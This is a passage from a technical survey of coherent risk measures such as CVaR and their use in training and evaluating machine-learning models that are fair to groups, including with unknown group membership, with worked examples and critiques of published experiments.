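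A φ-divergence ball meets the condition if it contains only distributions that P dominates, because the divergence E[φ(w)] depends only on the distribution of w. Chi-square and relative-entropy balls therefore have Kusuoka representations on a nonatomic space. The set of distributions that keep every named group's share of the population fixed generally fails the condition, because weight can move within groups but not between them. Wasserstein balls generally fail it too, because the Wasserstein distance depends on how similar the people are whose weights change.

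### Groups that cannot be split

Li and colleagues call nonatomicity a mild assumption because the underlying space can be taken as the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution. The assumption is reasonable for a measure of individual losses in a large population. But many fairness evaluations start from a short list of groups, and a measure defined only on those groups' losses cannot always be extended to a finer population.

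Pichler and Shapiro show that when all groups are the same size, every law-invariant coherent measure has a Kusuoka representation. Uğurlu proves this by comparing two lists of group losses. If the first list's CVaR is no higher than the second's at every α, then some average of rearrangements of the second list is at least as high as the first list in every group. By monotonicity, convexity and law invariance, the first list has no greater risk than the second. Uğurlu also cites a 2005 result by Leitner that, for groups of any size, a coherent measure has a Kusuoka representation if and only if it respects this CVaR ordering.

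When groups differ in size, law invariance may not restrict the risk measure. Suppose one group makes up 30% of the population and the other 70%, and the measure is 0.9 times the first group's loss plus 0.1 times the second's. This measure is coherent because it is the expected loss under a single distribution. It is also trivially law-invariant, because no two different pairs of group losses have the same distribution. For example, swapping losses of 0 and 1 between the groups changes the share of people with a loss of 1 from 70% to 30%.

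If the smaller group has a loss of 0 and the larger a loss of 1, this measure is 0.1, although the mean is 0.7. Every CVaR is at least the mean, so no weighted average of CVaRs can equal 0.1. The measure also violates Leitner's condition. It gives 0.5 to a model with a loss of 0.5 for everyone and only 0.1 to the model with losses of 0 and 1, although the first model has a lower CVaR at every α. Pichler and Shapiro credit an earlier two-outcome counterexample to Pflug and Römisch. Shapiro points out that every uncertainty set is trivially law-invariant whenever no two different collections of groups have the same total share.

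The problem remains even when some groups are equal in size. An example that follows a construction in Pichler and Shapiro divides the population into groups of 30%, 30% and 40%, and averages the losses of the first two. Any rearrangement that preserves the distribution of losses can at most swap those two groups' losses, so the measure is law-invariant even though it ignores 40% of the population.

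Shapiro states his condition for every probability space, but one direction of it can also fail when the space has atoms. Consider groups of 50%, 20% and 30%, and a set whose only distribution gives them weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The density ratios are 0, 1 and 8/3, and no other assignment of ratios to the groups has the same distribution, so the set meets the condition. But a loss of 1 for the first group alone has a risk of 0, while a loss of 1 for the other two groups, which also make up half the population, has a risk of 1. Shapiro's proof embeds the groups in a nonatomic space and then averages density ratios within each group, which can change the distribution of the ratios.

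An evaluator can avoid this by requiring law invariance, which means that the measure treats equal numbers of people alike, whichever group they belong to. In the example with groups of 30% and 70%, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a density ratio of 3 for the smaller group and 1/7 for the larger. If any 30% of people can receive the higher ratio, the result is a spectral measure with a weight of 0.857 on CVaR at α = 0.3 and 0.143 on the mean. When the larger group has a loss of 1 and the smaller a loss of 0, the value is 0.957 instead of 0.1. When the losses are reversed, it stays at 0.9. The new measure does not favour the smaller group as such, so an evaluator who wants to give a named group priority, for instance because of past discrimination, would have to give up law invariance.

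### When some probabilities are less certain than others

A law-invariant risk measure assigns the same risk to two losses that have the same distribution under P, even when the evidence for one distribution is much weaker. Shen and colleagues point to the financial crisis of 2008, when questionable estimates of mortgage default rates led many companies to hold too little capital. They propose partial law invariance, which requires identically distributed losses to have the same risk only if they depend on events with well-established probabilities.

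Suppose a census gives the distribution of ages precisely, while a small survey suggests that 50% of people have a certain disability, and the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution that keeps the ages fixed and puts the disability rate in that range. Under P, a loss of 1 for everyone above the median age and a loss of 1 for everyone with the disability both affect half the population. The worst-case expectation is 0.5 for the first loss and 0.7 for the second.

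Shen and colleagues prove that, for a coherent measure with the Fatou property, partial law invariance depends only on what the uncertainty set implies about the well-established events. They average each density ratio in the measure's closed convex set over people with the same value of the well-measured attribute, then add any limits of these averaged ratios. The measure is partially law-invariant if and only if the resulting set meets the rearrangement condition. In the example, the averaged ratio is 1 at every age because every distribution in the uncertainty set matches the census on age.

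## Applying risk measures to the losses of known groups

The risk measures above can be applied to any list of losses. In fairness research, the list often contains one average loss for each of a few named groups, such as men and women. Williamson and Menon imagine drawing a group at random, with probability equal to its share of the population. That group's average loss is then a random variable, L. Its mean is the ordinary expected loss, which they replace with a risk measure, R(L).

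Averaging losses within each group first removes differences between members of the same group. But it also makes CVaR depend on how errors are distributed between groups when individual losses are either 0 or 1. With two equal groups and α = 0.5, error rates of 0.20 and 0.20 give a CVaR of 0.20, while rates of 0 and 0.40 give 0.40.

### Seven axioms

Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. They define a fairness risk measure by seven axioms. The first five axioms in the table are their definition of a coherent risk measure, so every fairness risk measure is coherent. The reasons in the last column come mostly from the appendix to their preprint.

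| Axiom | Requirement | Reason in terms of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Averaging two lists of group losses gives at most the average of their risks | Splitting the population into groups shouldn't make the risk look smaller |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the risk | A change of units shouldn't change which model is best |
| Monotonicity | Lowering group losses never raises the risk | A model that is better for every group shouldn't count as riskier |
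| Lower semicontinuity | The risk can't jump upwards in a limit | None; it avoids technical problems and holds automatically for finitely many groups |
| Translation equivariance | Adding a constant to every loss adds it to the risk | An equal extra loss for everyone changes the average but not the unfairness |
| Aversity | Unequal losses have a risk above their mean | Departures from equal service should cost something |
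| Law invariance | Only the distribution of group losses matters | It shouldn't matter which group bears which loss |

A risk measure that isn't convex, such as a quantile, can miss losses when an evaluator considers groups one at a time. Suppose two of five equal groups have a loss of 1 and the others 0. The 0.7-quantile of these losses is 1. But if the evaluator takes each badly served group separately, with a loss of 0 for everyone else, the quantile is 0 both times, so the two results add up to 0. With CVaR, the separate results never add up to less than the CVaR of the combined losses. CVaR also never falls when an evaluator divides a group more finely, because averaging over a group removes the variation within it. If half of group E in the running example had a loss of 1.00 and the other half 0.20, listing the halves separately would raise CVaR at α = 0.1 from 0.60 to 1.00.

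Aversity excludes the ordinary mean, which satisfies the other six axioms. For groups of equal size, it excludes nothing else, because every other law-invariant coherent measure exceeds the mean when losses differ.

Law invariance guarantees anonymity only between groups of the same size. Williamson and Menon allow an evaluator to choose the groups' weights. Equal weights restore anonymity between groups, but they also make α a share of the groups instead of a share of the people. With five groups and α = 0.2, the measure is the loss of the group with the highest loss, whether that group contains 20% of the population or 2%. The paper's formula for training on a sample uses equal weights, so a developer who wants α to describe people has to weight the groups by size.

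### Mean plus deviation

Any fairness risk measure splits into the mean and a deviation,

R(L) = E[L] + D(L),

where D is zero if all groups have the same loss and positive otherwise. For the running example, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.60, made up of a mean of 0.20 and a deviation of 0.40. For the levelled-down model, the same CVaR is made up of a mean of 0.60 and no deviation.

The split suggests that a developer could also work in the other direction, by taking a familiar measure of inequality and adding it to the mean. This is safe only if the result is monotone. Williamson and Menon quote a test from a 2013 theorem by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which applies to deviations that are convex and meet a continuity condition. The measure is monotone exactly when

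D(L) ≤ largest loss − E[L]

for every L. In other words, the risk must never exceed the largest group loss.

The mean plus twice the standard deviation is not monotone, because this score can rise when one group's loss falls and no other group's loss changes. Suppose two equal groups both have a loss of 1, giving a score of 1. If a better model cuts the second group's loss to 0 and leaves the first group's unchanged, the mean falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.5. The score then rises to 1.5, so a developer who minimises it would reject the better model.

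This is the levelling-down problem, which parity gaps also have. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) applies this objection from political philosophy to algorithms. It argues that an unequal distribution of benefits can be preferable to an equal one if the unequal one brings higher welfare and lower risk overall, even when it doesn't make everyone better off. It also argues that one equal distribution can be preferable to another.

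Williamson and Menon recognise that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation isn't a fairness risk measure, but their Remark 9, which is the same in the preprint and the published paper, wrongly says that it fails convexity. It fails monotonicity, as the calculation above shows. The measure is convex because the standard deviation of the average of two lists is at most the average of their standard deviations, by the triangle inequality, and the mean of the average equals the average of the means. The error matters in practice because a developer who blames convexity might expect only a harder optimisation problem.

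A smaller multiplier only partly helps. For two equal groups, the mean plus λ standard deviations is monotone if λ is at most 1. But suppose that everyone has a loss of 1 and a new model cuts the loss to 0 for a group that makes up 20% of the population. With λ = 1, the score rises from 1 to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Such an improvement raises the score whenever the group's share is below λ²/(1 + λ²), which is a half for λ = 1 and a fifth for λ = 0.5. Every positive multiplier therefore penalises such improvements for sufficiently small groups.

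The multiplier on the CVaR deviation also needs a limit. Williamson and Menon's general training objective is E[L] + λD(L) for a "suitable" λ above 0. If D is CVaR minus the mean and λ is at most 1, the objective is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, so it is coherent. If λ = 2, the objective becomes 2CVaR(L) − E[L]. At α = 0.2 this gives 1.00 for the running example and 0.60 for the levelled-down model, so the developer would choose the levelled-down model.

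Williamson and Menon call a model approximately fair if its deviation D(L) is at most some chosen ε. The levelled-down model meets this condition however small ε is, so an evaluator comparing models should use R and keep D to describe how much of the risk comes from inequality.

### Differences that CVaR ignores

CVaR satisfies all seven axioms when α is below 1, but monotonicity guarantees only that helping a group never raises the risk, so the risk may stay the same. At α = 0.2, the losses of groups A to D in the running example could all fall to 0, or all rise to 0.60, without changing CVaR. A model with a loss of 0.61 for group E and 0 for everyone else would score slightly worse than the levelled-down model. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off group would accept that ranking, but most people who object to levelling down probably wouldn't.

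A larger α includes more groups but hides differences between them. At α = 0.4, CVaR is the average over groups D and E. Losses of 0.15 and 0.60 give the same CVaR as a loss of 0.375 for both, and group E's loss could rise to 0.65 without changing CVaR if group D's fell to 0.10. Aversity doesn't prevent this, because it compares the risk only with the mean over the whole population.

The equally weighted average of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.2 is a spectral measure that does distinguish these cases. It is 0.40 for the running example but would be 0.2875 if D and E both had a loss of 0.375. Williamson and Menon develop only CVaR and mention spectral measures as future work.

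The formula in the published version of their paper still incorrectly averages the nα largest group losses instead of the n(1 − α) largest. The same slip appears where the paper relates CVaR to an existing training method that averages the k highest individual losses. The objective used for training has the correct factor, so the slip doesn't affect the experiments.

### The 2019 experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the method on two datasets with two groups each. One was synthetic and had two features. The other was Adult, a standard collection of census records for predicting whether someone's income is above $50,000, with gender as the group. They trained linear classifiers at nine tail masses from 0.9 to 0.1 and repeated this over 100 random splits into 80% training data and 20% test data.

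The preprint measures accuracy by balanced error, the average of the error rates among actual positives and actual negatives. It measures unfairness by the violation of equality of opportunity, which is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that the model identifies. The published version instead reports the average of the two group losses and the absolute difference between them. With either pair of measures, a smaller tail mass reduced the disparity and worsened average performance. On a single split, the results were competitive with those of an earlier method that constrains the gap directly.

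These experiments were a limited test of CVaR, because with two equally weighted groups it adds little to older methods. For α of at least 0.5,

CVaR = mean + (1 − α)/(2α) × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the two losses. The multiplier reaches ½ at α = 0.5, where CVaR equals the larger loss, and CVaR stays there for every smaller α. Five of the nine settings therefore have the same objective, and any differences between their results must come from the optimisation or the tuning. The other four add between 0.06 and 0.33 of the gap to the mean.

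The preprint also includes a test with a continuous attribute, a weight in the Adult data that estimates how representative each person is. Almost every person had a different value and so formed a separate group. The smallest tail mass made the classifier's margins (how far each prediction falls on the right side of the decision boundary) more alike across people. But with one person per group, the risk measure is just the CVaR of individual losses. To treat age or income as an attribute of groups, an evaluator would have to average the losses of people with similar values.

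### Risk across classes and groups

Many classifiers have more than two possible outputs, and errors on different classes can affect groups differently. In *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, Dentcheva and Tian (2025) apply coherent risk measures in stages. They first compute a risk for each combination of true class and group, then combine the group risks within each class, and finally combine the results across classes. If the measure at every stage is coherent, the overall measure is also coherent.

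To combine groups they use the mean upper semideviation. Like the measure that Ang and colleagues study, it penalises only losses above the mean. In its simplest form it is

E[L] + κE[(L − E[L])₊], with κ between 0 and 1.

For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, the penalty is κp₁p₂ times the gap between their risks. Reducing the better-served group's risk widens the gap, but if κ is at most 1, the mean falls by more than the penalty rises. In the earlier example of two equal groups, cutting one group's loss from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.75 at κ = 1.

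This measure is mild because it can never double a group's weight, so a group that makes up 2% of the population can never count for more than 4%. In the running example, the measure is 0.28 at κ = 1, and group E makes up 36% of the worst distribution instead of 20%. The later paper, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026), also writes the penalty for several groups as a sum over pairs of groups. With more than two groups, this sum is a different measure, and it gives 0.292 for the running example even if each pair counts only once.

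In some of their 2025 experiments, Dentcheva and Tian treated each class as a group. They trained classifiers on images of three handwritten digits after moving 10% of the images into the wrong classes. In one set of results with κ = 0.05, the average test loss was lower than with ordinary training for all three digits, falling from 2.28 to 1.92, from 1.10 to 0.94 and from 3.56 to 2.92. Combining the class risks with a semideviation also worked better than combining them with fixed weights. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.730 over 30 runs, compared with 0.698 for the best fixed weights. But when they removed 90% of the pixels instead, in an experiment with six digits, a high κ, which means more caution, gave worse results than ordinary training.

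Their fairness experiment used a survey of drug consumption with 1,885 participants. The task was to predict whether someone had used a drug in the past year, and the groups were defined by gender. They flipped the recorded gender of 20% of the people in the training and validation data, left the test data clean, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' true positive rates by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal.

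| Method | Ratio of true positive rates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| Wasserstein-robust classifier with fairness constraints | 0.869 | 0.793 |
| Risk-averse classifier | 0.896 | 0.810 |

The improvement over the ordinary classifier is large compared with the variation between runs, but the lead of 0.027 over the Wasserstein method is not. Each method's ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the lead is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming the runs are independent. Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge that the intervals overlap.

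### Tests with up to ten groups

The 2026 experiments are larger, with 100 runs for each comparison. On the Adult data, the groups were either the two sexes or three racial groups, which made up 85%, 10% and 5% of the people. A second dataset, ACSPublicCoverage, records whether people in different US states have public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained on 20,000 people from California and tested on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. The table gives the lowest true positive rate in any group divided by the highest, averaged over the runs and, for the insurance data, over the states.

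| Data | Groups | Ordinary classifier | Risk-averse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 sexes | 0.833 | 0.953 |
| Adult | 3 racial groups | 0.743 | 0.876 |
| Insurance | 2 sexes | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Insurance | 5 racial groups | 0.747 | 0.819 |
| Insurance | 10 combinations of sex and race | 0.565 | 0.665 |

On the Adult data, with two groups defined by sex, an older method that limits the covariance between predictions and group membership did equally well, with a ratio of 0.948. On the insurance data, the methods with explicit fairness constraints did little better than the ordinary classifier and sometimes worse. With ten groups, one of these methods reached only 0.530. Dentcheva and Tian suggest that it overfitted because some groups had very few positive cases in the training data.

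The ratio becomes harder to interpret as the number of groups grows, because it compares the two most extreme rates and small groups have noisy rates. The paper therefore also tests whether the differences in true positive rates are larger than chance would produce. With ten groups, the test rejected equality for the ordinary classifier in 8.0% of cases and for the risk-averse one in 6.4%. It would reject a classifier with equal true positive rates about 5% of the time. The test has little power for small groups, but these figures suggest that much of the difference between 0.565 and 1 is sampling noise.

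Dentcheva and Tian conclude that fairness improves with essentially no loss of classification quality. That is true of the average over states, where the F1 scores with ten groups were 0.669 and 0.670. But the score rose from 0.627 to 0.651 in California and fell noticeably in Texas, from 0.675 to 0.640, with smaller falls in Georgia and Florida.

The paper also checks whether the method treats people within a group more unevenly. It gives each person a benefit of 0 for a false negative, 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a false positive, and computes an index of inequality within groups. The risk-averse classifier lowered this index by between 3% and 11%, while the constrained methods raised it slightly. But the index depends on the type of error. Within a single group, if 30% of predictions are wrong, the index is 0.214 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.062 when they are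 all false positives. A classifier can therefore lower its index by predicting "yes" more often, without becoming more accurate.

More frequent positive predictions might also explain part of the improvement in the ratios. If two groups' true positive rates rise from 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.70, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.86 although the gap stays at 0.10. Dentcheva and Tian varied κ at each stage separately. On Adult with two sexes, raising κ from 0 to 1 at the stage that compares groups increased the ratio from 0.851 to 0.950. On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the stage that compares classes, which puts more weight on the class with the higher risk. If that was the insured class, true positive rates would have risen in every group. This would also fit the lower F1 scores in Texas, Georgia and Florida, where fewer people have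 public coverage.

The experiment with corrupted group labels on Adult supports the same conclusion. When Dentcheva and Tian changed the recorded race of 20% of the training cases, the risk-averse classifier's ratio fell only from 0.876 to 0.874. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other two groups, fewer than a third of the people recorded in the smallest group belonged to it. A method that relied mainly on comparing the recorded groups would probably have lost more of its advantage than this one, whose stage for comparing classes doesn't use group labels.

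## Training for fairness when group membership is unknown

Developers often don't know which group each training case belongs to. Lenders in the United States, for example, are not allowed to ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Developers can still use CVaR in such cases, because they can compute it from the losses alone.

### A ceiling on every large group's loss

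CVaR at α is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the population. If a developer reduces CVaR at α = 0.1 to 0.30, no group with at least a tenth of the population has an average loss above 0.30, including groups nobody has identified. The bound is weaker for smaller groups. If losses can't be negative, a group with a share m below α has an average loss of at most α/m times CVaR, so in this example the bound for a 1% group is 3.

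In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) were the first to train models on a bound of this kind, using a chi-square ball instead of CVaR. They expect the bound to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss. It is loosest when a group with a low average loss contains a small fraction of members with very high losses.

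Suppose half the population belongs to a group in which one member in five has a loss of 0.50 and the rest have none. Another tenth of the population belongs to a second group, in which every member has a loss of 0.30. Everyone else has a loss of 0. The people with a loss of 0.50 make up a tenth of the population, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.50. The second group has the highest average loss, 0.30 compared with 0.10 in the first group, yet its loss could rise to 0.50 without changing CVaR. Training on CVaR would therefore focus first on the high losses in the first group.

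### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had a particular danger in mind. People whom a service treats badly tend to stop using it, and then they no longer supply training data. The next model serves them worse still. In their model of this process, the number of users in group k changes from one round to the next by

λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) ν(L_k) + b_k,

where L_k is the group's average loss, ν(L_k) is the share of its users who stay, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The developer retrains the model in every round on whoever is left.

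Their simplest example has two groups of equal size, one whose members all have the value −1 and one whose members all have the value 1. The model predicts a single number for everybody, the loss is the squared distance, and a group with loss L keeps a share exp(−L) of its users each round. The prediction with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. But if one group becomes slightly larger, this prediction moves towards its value, so its loss falls and a larger share of its members stay. The equation implies that a small lead grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 10%, each round. If the developer minimises the larger of the two group losses instead, the prediction stays at 0 whatever the group sizes, and the lead shrinks by 63% each round. With absolute distance as the loss, average-loss training is even less stable, because the best prediction jumps to the larger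 group's value as soon as the sizes differ. No retention function can prevent this.

A low enough loss in every round keeps a minority from shrinking below a chosen share of users. For example, suppose no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users, and one group supplies 30% of newcomers and starts above 20% of users. Proposition 4 of Hashimoto and colleagues implies that this group stays above 20% as long as it keeps at least 85% of its users each round. They concede that such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

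The first test of the idea used simulated data. Two clusters of users each gained 1,000 newcomers a round and lost users in proportion to its error rate. A single linear classifier could serve both clusters well, but the best classifier for either one was no better than guessing on the other. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the robust loss, it stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority made up only 1% of the data, robust training kept its accuracy at 75%.

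The second experiment used 366,361 tweets whose dialect was estimated to be either African-American English or Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on five mixes of the dialects, with each of the two training methods. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of these predictors. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix of users, and they simulated the rest of the experiment. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight fall for Standard American English.

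These figures are weaker evidence of a feedback loop than they look, because the experiment involved no real users deciding whether to stay, and it assigned each worker a dialect to retype regardless of how that worker writes. The experiment does show that the robust predictor was more useful for text in the minority dialect.

### A smaller ball is enough

Hashimoto and colleagues set the chi-square radius at (1/α − 1)², where α is the share of the smallest group. A group of that size is at a distance of only 1/α − 1 from the population, so a much smaller ball gives the same guarantee. Their proof gets the larger radius by using 1/α − 1 as a bound on the difference between the density ratio and 1 for every case, and then squaring that bound.

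| Smallest group, α | Sufficient radius, 1/α − 1 | Their radius, (1/α − 1)² | Smallest share their ball fully covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 361 | 0.3% |

A developer who wants to protect groups of 10% therefore protects every subpopulation down to 1.2%. The drawback is that a few extreme cases get more weight. The paper's threshold formula doubles the radius again because it takes its constant from Duchi and Namkoong, whose definition of the divergence includes a factor of ½ that Hashimoto and colleagues leave out.

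The paper's radius is too small for a group of more than half the population. For example, a group of 80% lies at distance 0.25 from the population, outside a ball of radius 0.0625. This doesn't affect the training method, which uses the share of the smallest group. In practice the threshold is also tuned, so the exact radius matters less than it appears to from the table.

### Error rates defeat the worst case

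CVaR has a more basic problem in classification. When losses are 0 or 1, it equals the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so it can produce ties between models but never reverse their ranking by accuracy. The table compares two models on five groups of equal size.

| Model | Error rate, groups A to D | Error rate, group E | Overall error rate | CVaR of individual errors, α = 0.2 | CVaR of group error rates, α = 0.2 |
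|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Second | 4% | 24% | 8% | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The CVaR of individual errors is lower for the second model, although its worst group has more than twice the error rate of the first model's worst group. The ceiling still holds, since 0.24 is below 0.4, but it doesn't help to choose between the models.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) first proved the result for φ-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. For example, with a chi-square radius of 4, error rates of 10% and 8% give worst-case expected losses of 0.70 and 0.62. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) gave the short proof for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Every law-invariant coherent measure on a nonatomic space has the same problem, because the error rate determines the whole distribution of a 0–1 loss.

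Because the error rate changes in jumps, developers train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Hu and colleagues show that this only partly helps. At a solution of robust training, each case has a weight that rises with its loss, so the same solution would satisfy the optimality conditions for ordinary average-loss training with a steeper loss function, which penalises large losses more. If the model can represent any function and the developer knows the true distribution, at least one solution of robust training is the most accurate classifier for the training population.

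In experiments with linear classifiers, robust training over a relative-entropy ball gave a higher average error rate than ordinary training on all eight datasets. The increase ranged from 0.1 percentage points on census data to 5.6 on satellite images. The accompanying theorem shows that a classifier with a higher average error rate can't have a lower worst-case error rate over the ball. Robust training therefore didn't lower the worst-case error rate either, although it minimizes the worst case of a smooth loss over the same ball.

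Robust training also helps little when a model doesn't have to trade one group off against another. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear regression is correctly specified and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise both the robust loss and the average loss. At the other extreme, a neural network that fits every training case perfectly has zero loss on both measures. Robust training matters between these extremes, when the model can't fit everyone well. Duchi and Namkoong give an example with squared error and several hidden groups, each spread around its own centre with the same normal noise. As α goes to 0, the estimate that minimises CVaR approaches the one that minimises the largest group loss, without using any group labels.

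Hu and colleagues' remedy lets the worst case change only the mix of categories that the developer specifies, such as classes or places of collection. On a dataset of printed capital letters, this cut the worst-case error rate over changes in the class mix from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. The developer also has to know the category of every training case, which brings back the need for labels.

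Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two of them misclassify the same case. Choosing among them at random leaves the average error rate at 10%, but no case has an expected loss above 0.2, so CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 1 for a single classifier to 0.2. This spreads the errors over more people, but it also gives people a reason to try again. Zhai and colleagues mention a credit applicant who reapplies until approved.

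### The worst case over attributes alone

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) defines the worst case over groups of cases selected by their attributes X alone, rather than over individual cases selected with their labels. Within each group, the labels keep their original distribution given X. The training objective is therefore the CVaR of the conditional risk R(X), the expected loss among cases with the same attributes. If the attributes in the table above identify only the group, the last column shows this objective, and the first model does better on it.

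The difference matters most when labels are noisy. In one example, 15% of cases lie to the left of zero and follow an exact line, while 85% lie to the right and are very noisy. The model is a line through the origin. Training to minimize average loss fits the right side, leaving an average loss of 1 on the left and 0.80 on the right. The worst individual cases are then mostly noisy points on the right, which no line could predict, while the worst attributes are mostly on the left, where a different line would help.

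In the threshold formula, this change replaces the loss by its conditional expectation, and

E[(R(X) − η)₊] = largest E[h(X)(ℓ − η)] over functions h with values between 0 and 1.

Since h depends only on the attributes, it can't pick out the people whose labels happened to be unlucky, unless h can be any function and everyone in a finite sample has a unique set of attributes. Ruling out this exception requires either several labels for each X or an assumption about how cases relate to one another.

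The method assumes that the expected loss R is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant L for each unit of distance between two people's attributes. Before comparing a high loss with the threshold, the method can shift part of it onto nearby cases, with a penalty that rises with distance. This largely averages away a single high loss among low ones, but a cluster of high losses remains. Setting L to 0 gives average-loss training, and an infinite L brings back the worst case over individual cases. The developer has to choose both L and a measure of distance that treats the right people as similar.

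The method's theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. With d attributes, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−(p − 1)/(d + 1)), where p is a setting between 1 and 2. With nine attributes and p = 2, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. An upper bound on the worst-case loss converges faster, at n^(−1/4), so halving its error takes 16 times as much. The method also adds a variable for every ordered pair of training cases, or ten billion variables for 100,000 cases. In simulations it did better than the theory suggests. Even with 50 attributes, it beat both alternatives on the worst 5% of the population once there were more than 1,000 cases.

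Duchi and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used here to predict who will reoffend. They split the test data into two groups in seven ways, such as Black and non-Black or female and male, and recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates each time. With average-loss training, these rates ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. CVaR over individual cases raised all seven by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Compared with average-loss training, the attribute-only method with the smaller of two values of L lowered six of the rates by 1.1 to 2.6 points and raised the seventh, for young and not young, by 0.4. The paper's text reports a 3% reduction between young and old, which doesn't match its table. The gains are small, but they came from the method that ignores label noise, as the theory predicts.

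The guarantee assumes that people with the same attributes face the same distribution of outcomes whatever group they belong to. This may not hold for reoffending, which may depend on factors that vary with race but aren't in the data, such as income or location. If such hidden factors can change the conditional risk by at most δ, monotonicity and translation equivariance imply that the worst-case loss rises by at most δ. Duchi and colleagues build such an allowance into training. Nobody can estimate δ from the recorded data alone, so it has to come from knowledge of the setting.

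### Mislabelled cases and outliers

Distributionally robust training gives the most weight to the cases with the highest loss, which include mislabelled ones. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data, since a cluster of corrupted records can easily look like a minority group.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed how serious the problem is on COMPAS. CVaR and chi-square training both gave lower accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. Both methods became accurate and stable after the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under a model trained on average loss. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the two robust methods deteriorated badly,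 while average-loss training deteriorated only slightly.

The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the 1,000 removed cases, which may not have been errors in the data. An ordinary model gets about 31% of COMPAS cases wrong, so many of the removed cases probably involved people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

Their repair, also called DORO, discards the share ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-square loss to the rest. The table gives the percent accuracy in the worst-served group. The model predicts blond hair in celebrity photographs for CelebA and toxicity in online comments for CivilComments.

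| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every comparison, though the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. The large gain on CelebA is surprising given the zero-one result. Plain CVaR training raised the overall error rate from 5% to 17%, so the CVaR of individual errors at α = 0.2 rose from 0.25 to 0.86. The worst group's accuracy still improved by more than 12 points because training on the smooth loss had moved errors away from that group, a change that the CVaR of individual errors doesn't measure.

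The theory behind trimming offers little protection at realistic settings. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees only that a group's average loss is at most 3.02 times a bound on the population's root mean square loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already limits the average loss of a group making up 10% of the population to 3.16 times that bound, whatever the training method. Trimming can also discard data from the people it is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, less than the 1% that some of the experiments discarded.

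*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The paper also finds that the error bounds are worse than those of standard robust statistics when the data contain outliers but the population doesn't change. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) builds the same kind of trimming into a Bayesian method and analyses the method's convergence, assuming that the trimming removes the outliers' influence as the dataset grows.

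### Choosing a model without labels

The accuracies in the table depended on group labels. Zhai and colleagues trained without them but used them in a validation set to choose α, ε and the pass through the data at which to stop. The stopping point matters a great deal, because under plain CVaR training on CelebA the worst group's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between passes, compared with 9 for average-loss training. Zhai and colleagues also tried selecting models without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR or the lowest trimmed CVaR, but none of the rules worked satisfactorily.

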